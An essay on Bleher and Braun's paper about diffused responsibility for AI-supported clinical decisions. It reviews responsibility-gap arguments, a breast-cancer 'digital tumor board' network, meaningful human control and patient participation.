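# Bleher and Braun's "Diffused responsibility": who answers for AI-supported clinical decisions

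## The responsibility-gap debate before the paper, 2004 to 2021

In January 2022 Hannah Bleher and Matthias Braun published *Diffused responsibility* in the journal *AI and Ethics*, about who answers for a medical decision that software has helped to shape. They claim that such software increases the number of people and organisations who could be responsible for a treatment, and that a "responsibility gap", in which harm occurs and nobody can properly answer for it, arises only when that spread of responsibility is managed badly. Both then worked at a chair of theological ethics at Friedrich-Alexander University Erlangen-Nuremberg. Braun, who had studied biology and Protestant theology, also led a research group there on the ethics and governance of new technologies, and took over a chair of social ethics in Bonn in October 2022, as the University of Bonn (2022) reported in *Matthias Braun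 receives ERC Starting Grant*.

When Bleher and Braun wrote "Diffused responsibility", the idea of a responsibility gap was more than seventeen years old, and philosophers still disagreed about whether such a gap existed.

### Control and knowledge

Bleher and Braun discuss AI-driven clinical decision support systems (AI-CDSS), which use machine learning on patient data to recommend or rank diagnoses or treatments for clinicians. Their running example is a "digital tumor board" for breast cancer. At an ordinary tumor board, oncologists, radiologists, pathologists and surgeons meet to review a patient's case and work out a treatment plan. The digital version is a neural network trained on physicians' past decisions. It takes in the patient's data, scores the options (radiation, systemic therapy, surgery) and lists similar earlier cases, but the physicians still make the decision.

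In a tradition that goes back to Aristotle, people are responsible for an act only if they had control over it and knew what they were doing and what might come of it. A nurse who injects the wrong drug because the manufacturer mislabelled the vial acts freely but does not know the drug is wrong. A surgeon whose hand jerks in a first, unexpected seizure knows what a scalpel does but cannot control the movement. Neither seems to deserve blame, unless the nurse ought to have checked the vial.

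A neural network makes both conditions harder to meet. Even its developers struggle to explain how it derived a particular score from a patient's data, so a physician who follows the score acts on grounds that nobody present can inspect. According to Porter's (2021) thesis on unforeseen harms from autonomous systems, the main claim of responsibility-gap arguments is that the humans around the machine have too little control and knowledge for anyone to hold them responsible.

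### How a gap is supposed to open

The term goes back to *The responsibility gap*, which Andreas Matthias, then at the University of Kassel, published in September 2004. He began with ordinary machines. By listing in the operating manual what a device will do in normal use, the manufacturer passes control to the operator, who accepts responsibility by switching the device on. Someone who burns down his house with a candle is therefore responsible for the fire, but if the candle explodes, the manufacturer is responsible, because candles do not normally explode. In some cases nobody is responsible and society absorbs the loss, as when a NASA technician steers a vehicle on Mars through a sandstorm, with radio signals that take twenty minutes to arrive, and the vehicle falls into a hole.

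Now suppose the vehicle learns. It stores images of the ground it has crossed, along with how hard each crossing was, and picks its route by comparing new terrain with old. It falls into a hole again. The operator gave no command that sent it there. The programmer can reply that the algorithm was sound and that the data behind the fatal turn reached the machine only on Mars. Matthias tells the same story about an elevator that adapts to the traffic in an office tower and strands an executive on the 34th floor for half an hour. The general argument runs like this:

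1. People are responsible only for what they control, and control includes knowing the relevant facts.
2. A learning machine changes the rules it acts on while it is in use.
3. Its maker therefore cannot predict or prevent what it does in a particular case, and neither can its operator, since no manual fixes its behavior any longer.
4. So neither of them meets the control condition, and it would be unjust to hold either responsible.

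He thought better engineering would not help, because a system that learns by trial and error has to make errors. He also did not think society would give up such machines, since tasks like automated diagnosis are too complicated for simple programs that people can verify.

The argument combines two problems. The first is opacity. A neural network stores what it has learned as a large matrix of weights that nobody can read directly, so testers can only feed it examples and watch the output. The second is that the machine keeps learning in use, so earlier test results may no longer apply. A hospital whose network stays fixed after training has only the first problem, and it can at least measure how often the network errs. Matthias anticipated this reply and dismissed it in a footnote, writing that a performance statistic cannot rule out an error in a particular case and so does not answer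 the question of responsibility. The most important question for medicine in the article is whether he was right about that.

Matthias's medical example was a system that identifies lung cancer cells in images of needle biopsies. Its makers had tuned it to miss fewer cancers, which meant more false alarms, and these can cause healthy people expense and considerable distress. Matthias thought it would be unjust to blame the programmer for the false alarms, because the system had been tuned to favor the less harmful kind of error. He also rejected the remedy of having a human expert check every diagnosis, because the system was meant for remote areas where no senior pathologist is available. The example therefore fits poorly with an AI-CDSS, which is designed for use by a clinician. His argument applies there only with a further claim, that supervision also fails when a machine has more information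 than its supervisor or works too fast to follow.

Robert Sparrow (2007), in *Killer Robots*, reached a similar place by elimination. He imagined an autonomous aircraft that deliberately bombs a column of soldiers who have laid down their weapons. There is no malfunction and no confusion in its orders, and a human pilot who did the same would face a war crimes charge. Sparrow went through the candidates:

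- **The programmer** may have warned the buyer that the system could attack the wrong targets, in which case responsibility passes to whoever deploys it. More importantly, a system that learns from its surroundings will make choices its programmers neither predicted nor encouraged. Blaming them would be like blaming parents for what their grown children do.
- **The commanding officer** looks like the natural choice, since an officer who orders artillery fire answers for shells that land off target. But if the machine really picks its own targets, the officer would be taking the blame for decisions that someone, or something, else made.
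- **The machine** cannot answer either. To hold it responsible we would have to be able to punish it, and punishment requires a capacity to suffer that would move us as human suffering does.

He compared such weapons to child soldiers, who are too autonomous for their commanders to control fully but not autonomous enough to be responsible themselves. He concluded that deploying these weapons would be unethical, because a just war requires that someone answer for the deaths in it.

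The passage in Sparrow's *Killer Robots* most relevant to clinical decisions concerns a fighter pilot who has the final say on whether to fire but relies on an AI system to sort friend from foe on the display. Sparrow left open whether the pilot is still responsible if the display is wrong. If the pilot were an oncologist and the display a ranked list of treatments, this would be very nearly Bleher and Braun's question. However, *Killer Robots* is not among the 69 references in their paper.

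### Whether medicine has one

Sparrow himself did not extend his conclusion to medicine. In *The promise and perils of AI in medicine*, first published in 2019 in the *International Journal of Chinese and Comparative Philosophy of Medicine*, he and Joshua Hatherley reject the idea of a responsibility gap, though they call it tempting. They point out that uncertainty is everywhere in medicine. A doctor rarely knows for sure whether a tumor will respond to a drug. If it does not and the patient dies, we ask whether the choice of drug was justified on the information the doctor had. We can ask the same about a doctor's decision to rely on an AI system without knowing exactly how it will perform for a particular patient.

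This directly contradicts Matthias's footnote, and Sparrow and Hatherley have the stronger argument wherever someone has properly measured the system's error rate. But in 2019 hardly anybody had. They note in their own survey that few of the promising diagnostic results had any clinical validation, so the comparison with a tested drug seems too favorable to these systems.

Sparrow and Hatherley's argument about medicine is more consistent with *Killer Robots* than one might expect. In that paper, Sparrow had said that if a weapon were merely unpredictable, the artillery analogy might be good enough and the officer would remain responsible. A responsibility gap would arise only if the machine made its own choices. He and Hatherley apply the same test to medicine, where a gap would require a system with agency, or at least pseudo-agency. They saw no such system on the horizon, even with deep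 learning.

Sparrow and Hatherley divide responsibility much as one would for any other complex technology. They hold the designer responsible for the system's design and performance, and the treating physician for acting on its output. The physician and the healthcare institution usually share responsibility for using the system. When a patient comes to harm, one asks which of these parties failed in an obligation. It may be that none did, but Sparrow and Hatherley deny that this amounts to a responsibility gap, just as there is no gap when a patient has an allergic reaction that nobody could reasonably have anticipated.

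The physician's share of responsibility looks hard to justify. The same authors also predict that using AI will become a moral requirement, and that doctors will have to defer to machines where they bring better outcomes than humans. A physician who must defer has little left to decide but still answers for the decision. They also describe automation bias, the habit of relying too much on a system that has usually been accurate. Operators of the Therac-25, a computer-controlled radiation machine that gave six patients overdoses, disregarded troubling clinical signs because they trusted the machine over their own expertise.

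Other philosophers deny the gap on broader grounds. Cindy Friedman's overview chapter, *Responding to the (techno) Responsibility Gap(s)*, distinguishes these sceptics from people who accept that gaps exist but see little cause for concern and from people who find them worrying. Daniel Tigard is one of the sceptics. In *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2020), he rejects the views of both the pessimists who want a moratorium on AI and the optimists who hope to bridge the gap, because both assume that technology has opened one. He holds a pluralist view of moral responsibility, on which people commonly assign it in complicated situations and to unconventional subjects.

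Bleher and Braun illustrate this position with pets. They cite Tigard and "Technologically blurred accountability", a 2017 chapter by Sebastian Köhler, Neil Roughley and Hanno Sauer, who also hold that AI leaves the established ways of assigning responsibility in place. Owners commonly answer for the damage their animals do, including in law, although they may have no direct control over the animal and no way to foresee the harm. The analogy works better against the legal half of Matthias's claim than against the moral half, though he mostly treated the two together. A rule that makes the owner pay compensates the victim, but it does not show that the owner of a dog that had never bitten anyone was to blame for the bite.

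In response to this kind of slippage, *Four responsibility gaps with artificial intelligence* (Santoni de Sio and Mecacci, 2021) distinguishes gaps in culpability, where nobody deserves blame; moral accountability, where nobody can explain and justify to those affected what happened; public accountability, where officials cannot account for their decisions to citizens; and active responsibility, where people do not recognize or take up their duty to prevent harm. Santoni de Sio and Mecacci object both to "deflationists", who dismiss the whole problem, and to "solutionists", who expect a new technical or legal tool to solve it. Distinguishing the four gaps is useful in the clinic because an insurer can fully compensate an injured patient even if nobody can tell her why the system favored surgery.

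### Too many candidates

Matthias and Sparrow rule out each candidate for responsibility until nobody is left. Two older ideas, neither of which depends on machines that learn, describe what happens when there are too many candidates.

In 1980 the political theorist Dennis Thompson described the "problem of many hands" in government, where so many officials contribute to a decision that it is difficult to hold any one of them responsible for the outcome. An AI-CDSS adds more contributors to hospital decisions that already involved many people. A bad recommendation may result from skewed historical data, a choice the developers made, the hospital's setup of the system, or a physician in a hurry. The philosopher Mark Coeckelbergh adds "many things" to the many hands, because the software itself consists of interconnected components. In such cases several people had some control and some knowledge,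 but it is unclear whether anyone had enough to be responsible for the result. This differs from Matthias's account, in which the control condition fails outright.

The bystander effect is a finding from social psychology that people are less likely to act when others could act too. Bleher and Braun cite Bibb Latané and John Darley's 1970 book *The Unresponsive Bystander* for it. Psychologists explain the effect partly by a diffusion of responsibility, the phrase that Bleher and Braun borrow. The problem of many hands arises mostly after the fact, when someone has to assign blame, whereas the bystander effect causes harm earlier by making people less likely to prevent it. If the developers assume that physicians will catch a bad score, and the physicians assume that the developers have tested for it, then nobody checks, and the patient is worse off whether or not a court can later determine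 who should have checked.

Braun had already applied several of these ideas to clinical practice. In April 2020 he, Patrik Hummel, Susanne Beck and Peter Dabrock published "Primer on an ethics of AI-based decision support systems in the clinic" in the *Journal of Medical Ethics*, and summarised it on the journal's blog in "Towards meaningful human control" (2020). They distinguish three types of system. A conventional one is an auxiliary tool, perhaps like a stethoscope, that takes in patient data and gives the clinician a statement to consider. An integrated one gathers data on its own and writes its results into the patient's record. With a fully automated one, no clinician is directly present, even for the decision. They argue that each step changes how doctor, patient and machine interact, and so changes the conditions for applying four concepts: trustworthiness, transparency, agency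 and responsibility.

The Primer discusses the problem of many hands, then considers the simple answer that the clinician, as the human in the loop, keeps final responsibility. Braun and his co-authors doubt that this answer will hold. The more complex the system, the less plausible it is to expect a clinician to second-guess it, and the burden of proof may shift to the doctor who departs from its advice. Either the clinicians who bear the responsibility can refrain from using powerful but opaque tools that might help their patients, or everyone involved can rethink how to attribute responsibility and liability. The Primer proposes "meaningful human control", in which clinicians and patients deliberate together about whatever risks remain. It says much less about who is responsible if the patient is harmed after they have deliberated.

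## The paper's argument, January 2022

### The digital tumor board

The neural network in Bleher and Braun's running example existed as a research prototype. Yang, Tresp and Fasching built it for physicians who must take in more and more data about each patient before choosing a treatment, often at a tumor board, and described it in *Predictive Modeling of Therapy Decisions in Metastatic Breast Cancer* (2017). Fasching works at the university hospital in Erlangen, and FAU, the university where Bleher and Braun then worked, lists an "automated tumor board" among his topics.

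To help such a board, Yang and colleagues trained their network to predict what physicians would decide. They did not have it predict how a patient would fare under each treatment, because such predictions are unreliable when the data contain too few recorded outcomes, or when physicians give the harsher treatments to sicker patients, which makes those treatments look worse than they are. A high score for surgery therefore means that physicians usually chose surgery for patients with similar records, not that the patient is likely to do well after the operation.

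The data covered 2,869 patients in Germany with metastatic breast cancer. For each patient the researchers had 26 background features, such as age, family history and findings on the primary tumor, and a dated series of recurrences, clinic visits and treatments. They cut each history at every point where a physician had prescribed something, which gave them 16,314 sequences, each ending in a decision for the network to predict. One part of the network, the encoder, compresses a history of any length into a list of numbers of fixed length. A second part, the decoder, follows the order in which a physician decides. It first gives probabilities for radiotherapy, systemic therapy (drugs) and surgery, and then for the details within each:

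P(mastectomy) = P(surgery) × P(mastectomy, given surgery)

So if the network puts surgery at 0.6, and mastectomy at 0.5 once surgery is chosen, mastectomy gets a score of 0.3.

On patients outside its training data, the best version of the network reached an AUROC of 82.1%. Roughly, this means it scores a case where physicians chose a given treatment above a case where they did not about 82 times in 100, compared with 50 for guessing. The ranked list was less impressive. On average, physicians had chosen 4.4 of the 39 possible treatment features, and a reader had to go 8.3 places down the list to find them all. With a list that always put the most common choices first, the reader had to go 13.9 places down.

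The network lists as similar the earlier patients whose compressed histories are closest to the new patient's. Yang and colleagues expected physicians to have more confidence in a recommendation if similar patients had received the same treatment. But the list is not an independent check, because the same encoder is used to produce both the score and the list, and anything it misses about a patient is missing from both.

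Yang, Fasching and colleagues (2016), in *Predictive Clinical Decision Support System with RNN Encoding and Tensor Decoding*, had earlier tried a smaller version on 1,245 patients, for radiotherapy decisions only. They also described how a clinic might use it. A physician who prescribes something outside the top recommendations would get an alert to reconsider or to document the reasons in more detail, while a physician who follows the recommendations would not. The design thus already included the shift in the burden of proof that worried Braun and his co-authors in their 2020 Primer.

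By 2026 general-purpose language models could do much of this without special training. In *Large Language Models as Decision Support in Breast Cancer Management*, GPT-5.5 matched 90.8% of 688 past decisions by a real breast cancer team, though it matched less often on individualized surgery such as reconstruction. Physicians had also begun to try such models alongside working tumor boards. In *Augmenting Head and Neck Multidisciplinary Tumor Board Recommendations* (2026), one board amended its recommendation after a model's output drew attention to a scan finding nobody had followed up.

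Bleher and Braun admitted that it was unclear how the 2017 system would fit into daily clinical work or improve on the ordinary board. They thought it could at best support such a board.

### Diffusion and its mismanagement

Bleher and Braun define diffusion of responsibility as a situation in which several agents could be responsible and responsibility could be attributed in several ways. Their longer definition adds that these attributions are uncertain, or that no administrative, legal or social structure has settled them. Several parties can be responsible with very little uncertainty, for example if a contract fixes the shares of a hospital, a surgeon and a manufacturer. The problems the paper describes come mostly from the uncertainty.

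Diffusion can arise because many parties are involved, or because new technology changes how people work. Both can happen without AI, and Bleher and Braun take examples from ordinary hospital law. They think diffusion can also do good, by unsettling an unfair arrangement and making room for a fairer one. They give no worked example, but one can imagine a hospital where junior physicians have always taken the blame for faulty equipment, until a new system forces everyone to renegotiate who answers for what.

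Bleher and Braun's central claim is that responsibility gaps are "products of mismanaged diffusions of responsibility". They see gaps as a risk of using an AI-CDSS, but neither inherent in it nor a necessary result. In their account, a gap begins with a situation so complex or unforeseen that nobody can say directly who is responsible. People name a series of agents or leave the question open, and then no one dares to take responsibility. In the worst case, the attribution becomes so vague that a gap in control or knowledge emerges, and the patient cannot establish a claim for damages.

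Matthias treated the lack of control as a fact about learning machines and concluded from it that no one was responsible. Bleher and Braun reverse the order, arguing that confusion about responsibility comes first and can itself produce the lack of control. If that is right, the remedy is to organize responsibility early. They call this a "resource-oriented" perspective, which starts from the available ways of assigning responsibility instead of from what is missing.

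### What caused the harm

Suppose the digital tumor board recommends surgery over radiotherapy, and the clinician adjusts the treatment accordingly. But the patient's health made surgery risky, and she suffers serious harm. Bleher and Braun introduce this case when they discuss moral responsibility, but it can also illustrate the other two levels at which they think responsibility diffuses, the causal and the legal.

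At the causal level, Bleher and Braun ask whether the error came from the learning algorithm, a biased data set, the collection of the data or the way someone used the system. They expect the network's opacity to make this very hard to answer.

For this patient, tracing the error might be easier than Bleher and Braun expect. The inputs that Yang and colleagues list include the patient's age, tumor, metastases and earlier treatments, and a general rating of how well she is functioning. They do not include heart disease, lung disease or other illnesses that make an operation dangerous. A weak heart could affect the network's output only by lowering that general rating. An investigator could learn this from the list of inputs, without understanding the network's weights. The error would then be due partly to the people who chose the inputs and partly to a clinician who had the full medical record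 and did not use it. Other errors, such as a subtle skew in how the network weighs certain combinations of features, would be much harder to trace.

Bleher and Braun give reasons to want an explanation of the score. A clinician has to justify the treatment to the patient, the patient has to give informed consent, and a patient who knows the grounds for a decision can contest it afterwards.

The group behind the network also worked on this. In *Explaining Therapy Predictions with Layer-wise Relevance Propagation in Neural Networks*, Yang, Tresp and colleagues trained a related network to choose between antihormone therapy and chemotherapy. They then divided the predicted probability backwards through the network, layer by layer, giving each neuron a share in proportion to its contribution, until every input feature had a relevance score. For one patient, whom the network assigned to chemotherapy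 with a probability of 0.916, the features with the largest scores were her lung and brain metastases and her young age.

This method can only divide relevance among features that the network receives. In the surgery case, it would have shown which facts favored surgery, but the clinician would still have had to notice that a weak heart was not among them. Explanations also leave a lot of room for interpretation. Complete remission of metastasis was among the features that most often counted towards chemotherapy. Yang and colleagues took it as a hint of progressing cancer, although remission normally means that the signs of cancer have gone.

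Bleher and Braun discuss "Artificial intelligence and black-box medical decisions" (2019), in which the philosopher Alex London objects to the demand for explanations. He argues that physicians' decisions mix experience, association and causal evidence, and are no more consistent or explainable than a machine's. He therefore thinks hospitals should care first about whether someone has tested a system's accuracy and reliability, and he warns that explanations can mislead. Bleher and Braun partly agree. They point out that most patients take a drug without knowing its biochemistry, and that clinicians use the software in a CT scanner without knowing how it processes the image. They conclude that the need for explanation depends on the context, and leave the criteria for further discussion.

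The group's own work contains a little evidence for London's view of physicians. A clinician re-evaluated 69 of the cases in the chemotherapy study and matched the actual treatment in 75.4% of them, compared with 81.2% for the network. The comparison does not prove much about physicians in general, because it involved only one clinician and Yang and colleagues had picked a type of patient whose treatment physicians often disagree about.

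London's preferred remedy is harder to apply to the digital tumor board than Bleher and Braun suggest. The board's makers measured accuracy as agreement with physicians' past decisions, so a network could score perfectly and still repeat all the physicians' mistakes. Validating the network the way a company validates a drug would require showing that patients do better when the board uses it, and the 2017 experiments were not designed to show that.

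### Who deserves blame

Bleher and Braun describe two versions of the surgery case. In one, the clinician would have decided differently without the system. In the other, the clinician fundamentally disagreed with the recommendation but followed it because the system had always been right before. They ask whether it is fair to hold only the clinician accountable, but do not answer.

The second clinician seems to be in the worse position. A good track record is a reason to trust a system, but a weak one when the patient's main risk factor is not among the inputs, and this clinician already had doubts. But an alert that requires written reasons for every departure from the list makes such doubts harder to act on, so whoever decided to install it shares responsibility for the result.

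Bleher and Braun's list of other candidates is long:

- the developers who designed the system
- the company that provides it
- the hospital that operates it
- the data subjects, meaning everyone whose records went into it
- the patient, if a more automated system gives her advice directly and she follows it

The data subjects are an odd entry in the list of contributors. A woman whose 2015 treatment record helped train the network made a very small causal contribution to its scores, but she had no say in them and no way of knowing about them. Including her shows that the list can extend very far and may contain people who could not be to blame.

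Bleher and Braun report that the prevailing opinion is that AI systems are not full moral agents, because they lack emotions, freedom or self-awareness. Some philosophers look for a middle position. Sven Nyholm thinks people can acceptably interpret robots as agents of some sort. Dorna Behdadi and Christian Munthe want to replace the question of whether machines meet the conditions for moral agency with the question of how far they should have a place in practices where people normally assign responsibility. Bleher and Braun reply that giving the system a moral status does not settle who is responsible. This seems right, because the harmed patient would be no closer to knowing who should have checked her heart if the hospital called its network a "quasi-moral agent".

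Bleher and Braun add a harder case, in which the system ran precisely and its users did everything correctly, but the historical data were skewed. The network might then recommend less effective treatment for patients who are older or overweight, or who have a rare genetic predisposition. The digital tumor board is especially vulnerable to this because it learned from physicians' decisions, so if they had undertreated older women, it would score undertreatment highly. Explanations would not easily expose the problem. In the chemotherapy study, old age often counted towards the milder antihormone therapy, and Yang and colleagues considered this sound practice because chemotherapy has severe side effects. A prejudice against treating older patients aggressively could produce the same relevance score.

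### Who must answer in law

German hospitals already spread legal responsibility over several parties. Bleher and Braun write that the head physician is responsible for a department, and the hospital's management for staff and equipment. Depending on the contracts, the attending physician, the medical director, the hospital or all of them may have to answer for a bad outcome. A patient can still sue the attending physician personally for malpractice.

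An AI-CDSS fits awkwardly into this scheme. The harmed patient could argue that the hospital is liable because the software is equipment, or that the physicians are liable because the choice of surgery was a medical decision. Bleher and Braun review the options that European lawyers were then discussing. Legislators could make the machine a legal person. They could widen product liability, for instance by obliging manufacturers to stop or withdraw a faulty system. They could also make users strictly liable, as drivers and pet owners are in some cases, so that users pay for damage even when they are not at fault.

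The paper endorses none of these. Bleher and Braun argue that lawmakers should first find out how roles in the clinic are changing and let everyone concerned state their claims. Patients may supply data from wearable devices during chemotherapy, for example, and physicians may delegate recording results to a machine. This is sensible advice for legislators, but it offers little help to a patient who wants to know whom to sue now.

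Bleher and Braun's claim that gaps in responsibility come from bad management is easiest to defend at the legal level. Legislators can close a gap in liability by deciding who pays, but they can't make a surgeon deserve blame by passing a law.

### Vulnerability, daring and revision

These three levels rest on a view of what responsibility is for, which Bleher and Braun ground first in human vulnerability. They follow the French philosopher Emmanuel Lévinas, who described responsibility as a person's response to the claim of another. People do not choose to be open to such claims. The paper also uses vulnerability in a more everyday sense, to mean that people can suffer when others disregard their basic claims. Without that danger, nobody would need to take responsibility for anyone. An inquiry should therefore begin with the person harmed and what she needs from others, and also ask what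 the possible culprits did.

The second ground is "daring", which they take from the theologian Dietrich Bonhoeffer. Someone who takes responsibility accepts that the action may go wrong in ways nobody can foresee. They connect this idea with the American pragmatist John Dewey, who held that uncertainty, not certainty, guides ethical action. Ignorance is therefore a weaker excuse here than it is for Matthias. Sparrow and Hatherley's comparison with a drug that may not work also weakens this excuse.

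But the risk also falls on the patient, who has the operation for which the physician dares to take responsibility. Anyone who praises the physician's willingness to act under uncertainty has to explain what makes a particular risk acceptable to the patient. Bleher and Braun leave this to reflection on principles in each situation.

The third ground is openness to revision. Any assignment of responsibility is provisional, just as parents are responsible for a child only until the child can take over. If developers found a way to build systems that identify causes in the data, or if a system began to consult with patients directly, hospitals would have to reassign responsibility. This is plausible for future cases, but a patient who has already had the wrong operation needs an answer that does not change, and the rules in force on the day of her treatment matter more to her than better ones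 a year later.

### Whether more candidates answer Matthias

If Matthias is right that the clinician and the developer have too little control to deserve blame, adding the provider, the hospital and the data subjects does not obviously help, because they may have too little control as well. Bleher and Braun cannot easily dismiss this objection. They describe a responsibility gap much as he does, as a point at which no agent has enough control to be held responsible, and they say that it is virtually impossible to know or control how the digital tumor board processes its data.

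Their best reply is that he considers only control over what the machine does in the particular case. Other people controlled other things, mostly earlier. The designers chose the inputs. The hospital decided which patients to use the system for and whether to audit its results, and the clinician could read the patient's record. None of them could have predicted her score, but each could have made a harmful score less likely or easier to catch. Anyone who neglected such a task had control over it and can deserve blame for neglecting it. The reply also gives "mismanaged" a clear meaning. On this reading, a gap opens because people failed to divide up the tasks when they could have.

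The paper's argument handles the surgery case well. It works less well for the case of the skewed data if nobody could reasonably have discovered the skew. Everyone did their part in that case, so Matthias's conclusion about blame still holds. Bleher and Braun could appeal to vulnerability and daring to argue that someone must still respond to the patient's claim, and that a hospital can commit to doing so in advance without having controlled the outcome. It is reasonable to ask this of a hospital, but it secures the patient an explanation and compensation, and doesn't answer Matthias's complaint that nobody could justly be blamed.

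The central claim also needs a test of good management that does not mention gaps. Otherwise one could call any gap a sign of mismanagement, and no case could count against the claim. The paper's three proposals indicate what good management would involve, but not how much of it a hospital needs before a remaining gap would disprove the claim.

### Being responsible and feeling responsible

Bleher and Braun describe the bystander effect as a situation in which no one "feels responsible enough to act responsibly". In the same paragraph they turn to law, where diffusion means that a court cannot assign responsibility to a particular agent because the legal conditions are not met or only partly met. The paper moves from what people feel to who is actually responsible without marking the change.

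People can feel more or less responsible than they are. Bystanders who watch someone drown while each waits for another to jump in may feel little responsibility, even though any of them who could easily have helped had a duty to do so. A surgeon may feel terrible for years about a death that nobody could have prevented.

The bystander effect explains how patients come to harm better than it explains how responsibility gaps arise. Suppose all the specialists on a tumor board could have seen that the patient's heart was weak, and each assumed that a colleague had looked. Each felt less responsible because the others were there. But they all had the knowledge within reach, and checking was part of their job, so several people are to blame and there is no responsibility gap. Bleher and Braun could answer that the feeling still matters, because when nobody feels responsible nobody checks, and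 then nobody knows. That is true, and it is a good reason to take the bystander effect seriously in hospitals. However, ignorance that comes from not bothering to look does not excuse anyone, as with the nurse who ought to have checked the vial.

The difference affects what a hospital should do. Naming one physician who must compare every score with the patient's full record would probably prevent the harm in the surgery case. If the fault lies in skewed data, the same rule would make that physician feel responsible, and look responsible to everyone else, for an error that nobody on the ward could detect.

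## The paper's proposals and what has become of them, 2022 to 2026

Bleher and Braun reject any "one-size-fits-all" division of responsibility for a bad recommendation among the clinician, the developer and the hospital, because the right division for a database will probably differ from the right one for a system's security, and because people and machines work together differently in each setting. They assign no shares themselves, but propose arrangements through which the people concerned can divide responsibility and later revise the division. Controllability options are ways to monitor or intervene in a system and its use of data. They are built in at the design stage and should make it easier to establish what caused a harm. Participation concerns how people work with the system, and bears mainly on moral responsibility. Fault management covers what happens after an error, including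 legal claims.

### Controllability options

Bleher and Braun's one concrete example of a controllability option is dynamic consent, which lets people who have supplied data follow its use and change their permissions over time. A woman whose record helped to train the digital tumor board could learn that a hospital now used her record to score treatments, and could withdraw it. This gives her some control over her data but does little for the patient in the surgery case, whose weak heart was not among the network's inputs. Dynamic consent could also skew the training data further if some groups of patients withdrew more often than others.

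Monitoring would help that patient more. A hospital could log every score, compare the recommendations for older and younger women with similar tumors, and follow up patients after treatment. Bleher and Braun call for monitoring and oversight but do not describe a scheme like this. To avoid discrimination and violations of personal rights, they want designers to work out case by case which controls a system needs and to keep revising them.

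Monitoring also affects who deserves blame. Bleher and Braun note that if the digital tumor board proved prone to malfunctions, responsibility could shift to its developers, provider or users, depending on who knew of the problem and who should have had it under control. A hospital that checks its results every month will find a skew sooner and can then no longer plead ignorance. Controllability options could therefore close some of the responsibility gaps that Matthias described. But they also give a hospital that fears blame a reason not to check, so they would probably work only if monitoring were compulsory.

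Braun kept working on "meaningful human control", which he and his co-authors had proposed in their 2020 Primer. Hille, Hummel and Braun (2023), in *Meaningful Human Control over AI for Health?*, reviewed how writers on health used the phrase. They searched five databases and a collection of 84 AI ethics guidelines, kept 42 documents, and coded 168 passages for questions such as who makes control possible, who exercises it and who checks it. Depending on the question, between 103 and 161 of the 168 passages gave no answer. Writers who did name someone usually said that designers make control possible (19 mentions) and that clinicians exercise it (25). Writers named patients as the people in control only five times, and hardly anyone said who should check whether control existed.

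Hille and colleagues concluded that health had no robust concept of meaningful human control. They proposed that the people involved repeat a cycle of enabling, exercising and evaluating control. Their search ended in September 2021 and covered only documents containing the exact phrase "meaningful human control", so it missed later work and any work on clinical oversight that used other terms.

Besides the usual view that responsibility requires control, Hille and colleagues also suggest that clinicians, and presumably others, have a prior responsibility to prevent situations in which control is missing. This supports the reply to Matthias that people can deserve blame for what they neglected earlier. But the review also quotes work on surgical robots by Fanny Ficuciello and colleagues, in which a surgeon can rebut a charge of responsibility by showing that she carefully carried out her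 control duties. If everyone else involved can show the same, the patient still has nobody to blame.

Hille and colleagues warn that a hospital could have meaningful human control (MHC) over a system and still be wrong to use it. In a blog post, *Outgrowing the infancy?*, they call misuse of the MHC label "MHC-washing", after greenwashing.

Pozzi and Santoni de Sio (2026), in *Epistemic Justice as a Condition for Meaningful Human Control Over Medical AI*, object that neither this review nor Braun's earlier work specifies when anyone has meaningful human control. They use two conditions that Santoni de Sio had developed with Jeroen van den Hoven. Under the "tracking" condition, the people and software together must respond to the relevant reasons of the relevant people. Under the "tracing" condition, at least one person involved must understand what the technology can do and recognize their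 own moral responsibility for its behavior.

The tracking condition gives a test for the digital tumor board. Suppose a patient would accept a higher risk of recurrence to avoid an operation. The network scores treatments by what physicians usually chose, so her preference can change the decision only if someone at the meeting raises it and the others take it seriously. If that doesn't happen, the board lacks meaningful control in this sense, even though physicians made the final decision.

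Omeljančiuk, Peičius and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Algorithmic Oversight*, require that clinical judgment take precedence over the system's output, that nobody force clinicians to follow it, and that clinicians keep their authority, including over the choice of tools. They also require that the system's results be traceable and explainable and that patients know about its use. They recognize that a hospital can formally allow clinicians to override a system and still penalize them for doing so, because departing from the recommendation may take staff time and require extra tests.

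A right to override also helps only if the clinician disagrees with the system. Omeljančiuk and colleagues cite research by Rosenbacke and colleagues in which clinicians tended to accept the system's agreement with their first assessment uncritically. This led to "false confirmation" errors in an estimated 5% to 30% of decisions, and explanations did not meaningfully reduce the tendency. The digital tumor board may be especially prone to this problem, because it can share the physicians' mistakes.

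### Participation

Bleher and Braun want patients to help develop these systems from the start. For systems already in use, they suggest a digital participation service, possibly an app, through which patients could send feedback and get legal, medical and technical advice about, for example, the digital tumor board. They also say patients, clinicians and developers should discuss who answers for what and look for a consensus. They do not say what should happen if the parties fail to agree. Disagreement seems likely wherever money is at stake, since a manufacturer and an injured patient want different things from a liability rule.

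*Indecision on the use of artificial intelligence in healthcare* (Schneider, Liedtke and colleagues, 2025) gives some idea of what German patients would ask for. It draws on three focus groups, held by video call between April 2021 and April 2022, with 18 patients recruited through self-help groups. The groups covered kidney medicine (five patients), surgery (six) and home ventilation (seven), and each discussed a hypothetical system for its field, such as a surgical aid that recommends where to cut.

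Participants mostly assigned responsibility to the professional who makes the decision. One said, "whoever has the decision has the responsibility". Another wanted the law to establish in advance that the surgeon remains solely responsible, so that patients would not have to pursue the manufacturer. Participants also named producers, developers, IT specialists and hospitals, but they thought companies were hard to reach and worried that a patient would have to prove that the device had gone wrong.

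The sample was small, the participants were probably more engaged in their care than most patients, and none had experience of an AI-CDSS in their own treatment. Their reasons are still informative: they wanted a person they could talk to and a claim they could realistically bring. Even if the surgeon was not solely to blame, a hospital could meet both wishes by naming one physician as the patient's contact and having an insurer pay first and recover the money from others later.

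Other studies found less agreement. In *Ethically aligning a cardiovascular AI-DSS to exclude coronary artery disease*, most respondents held professionals fully responsible, but some cardiologists hesitated to accept this for an opaque system, and the suggestion to share responsibility came mostly from patients. Participants in *Exploring the Ethical and Practical Considerations of Artificial Intelligence* disagreed about sharing responsibility. One healthcare provider argued that if a model breaks after six months and the organization has not monitored it, the organization is accountable too. Others feared that patients would no longer know who was responsible for their care. Participation can reveal such disagreements, but someone still has to decide which view to adopt.

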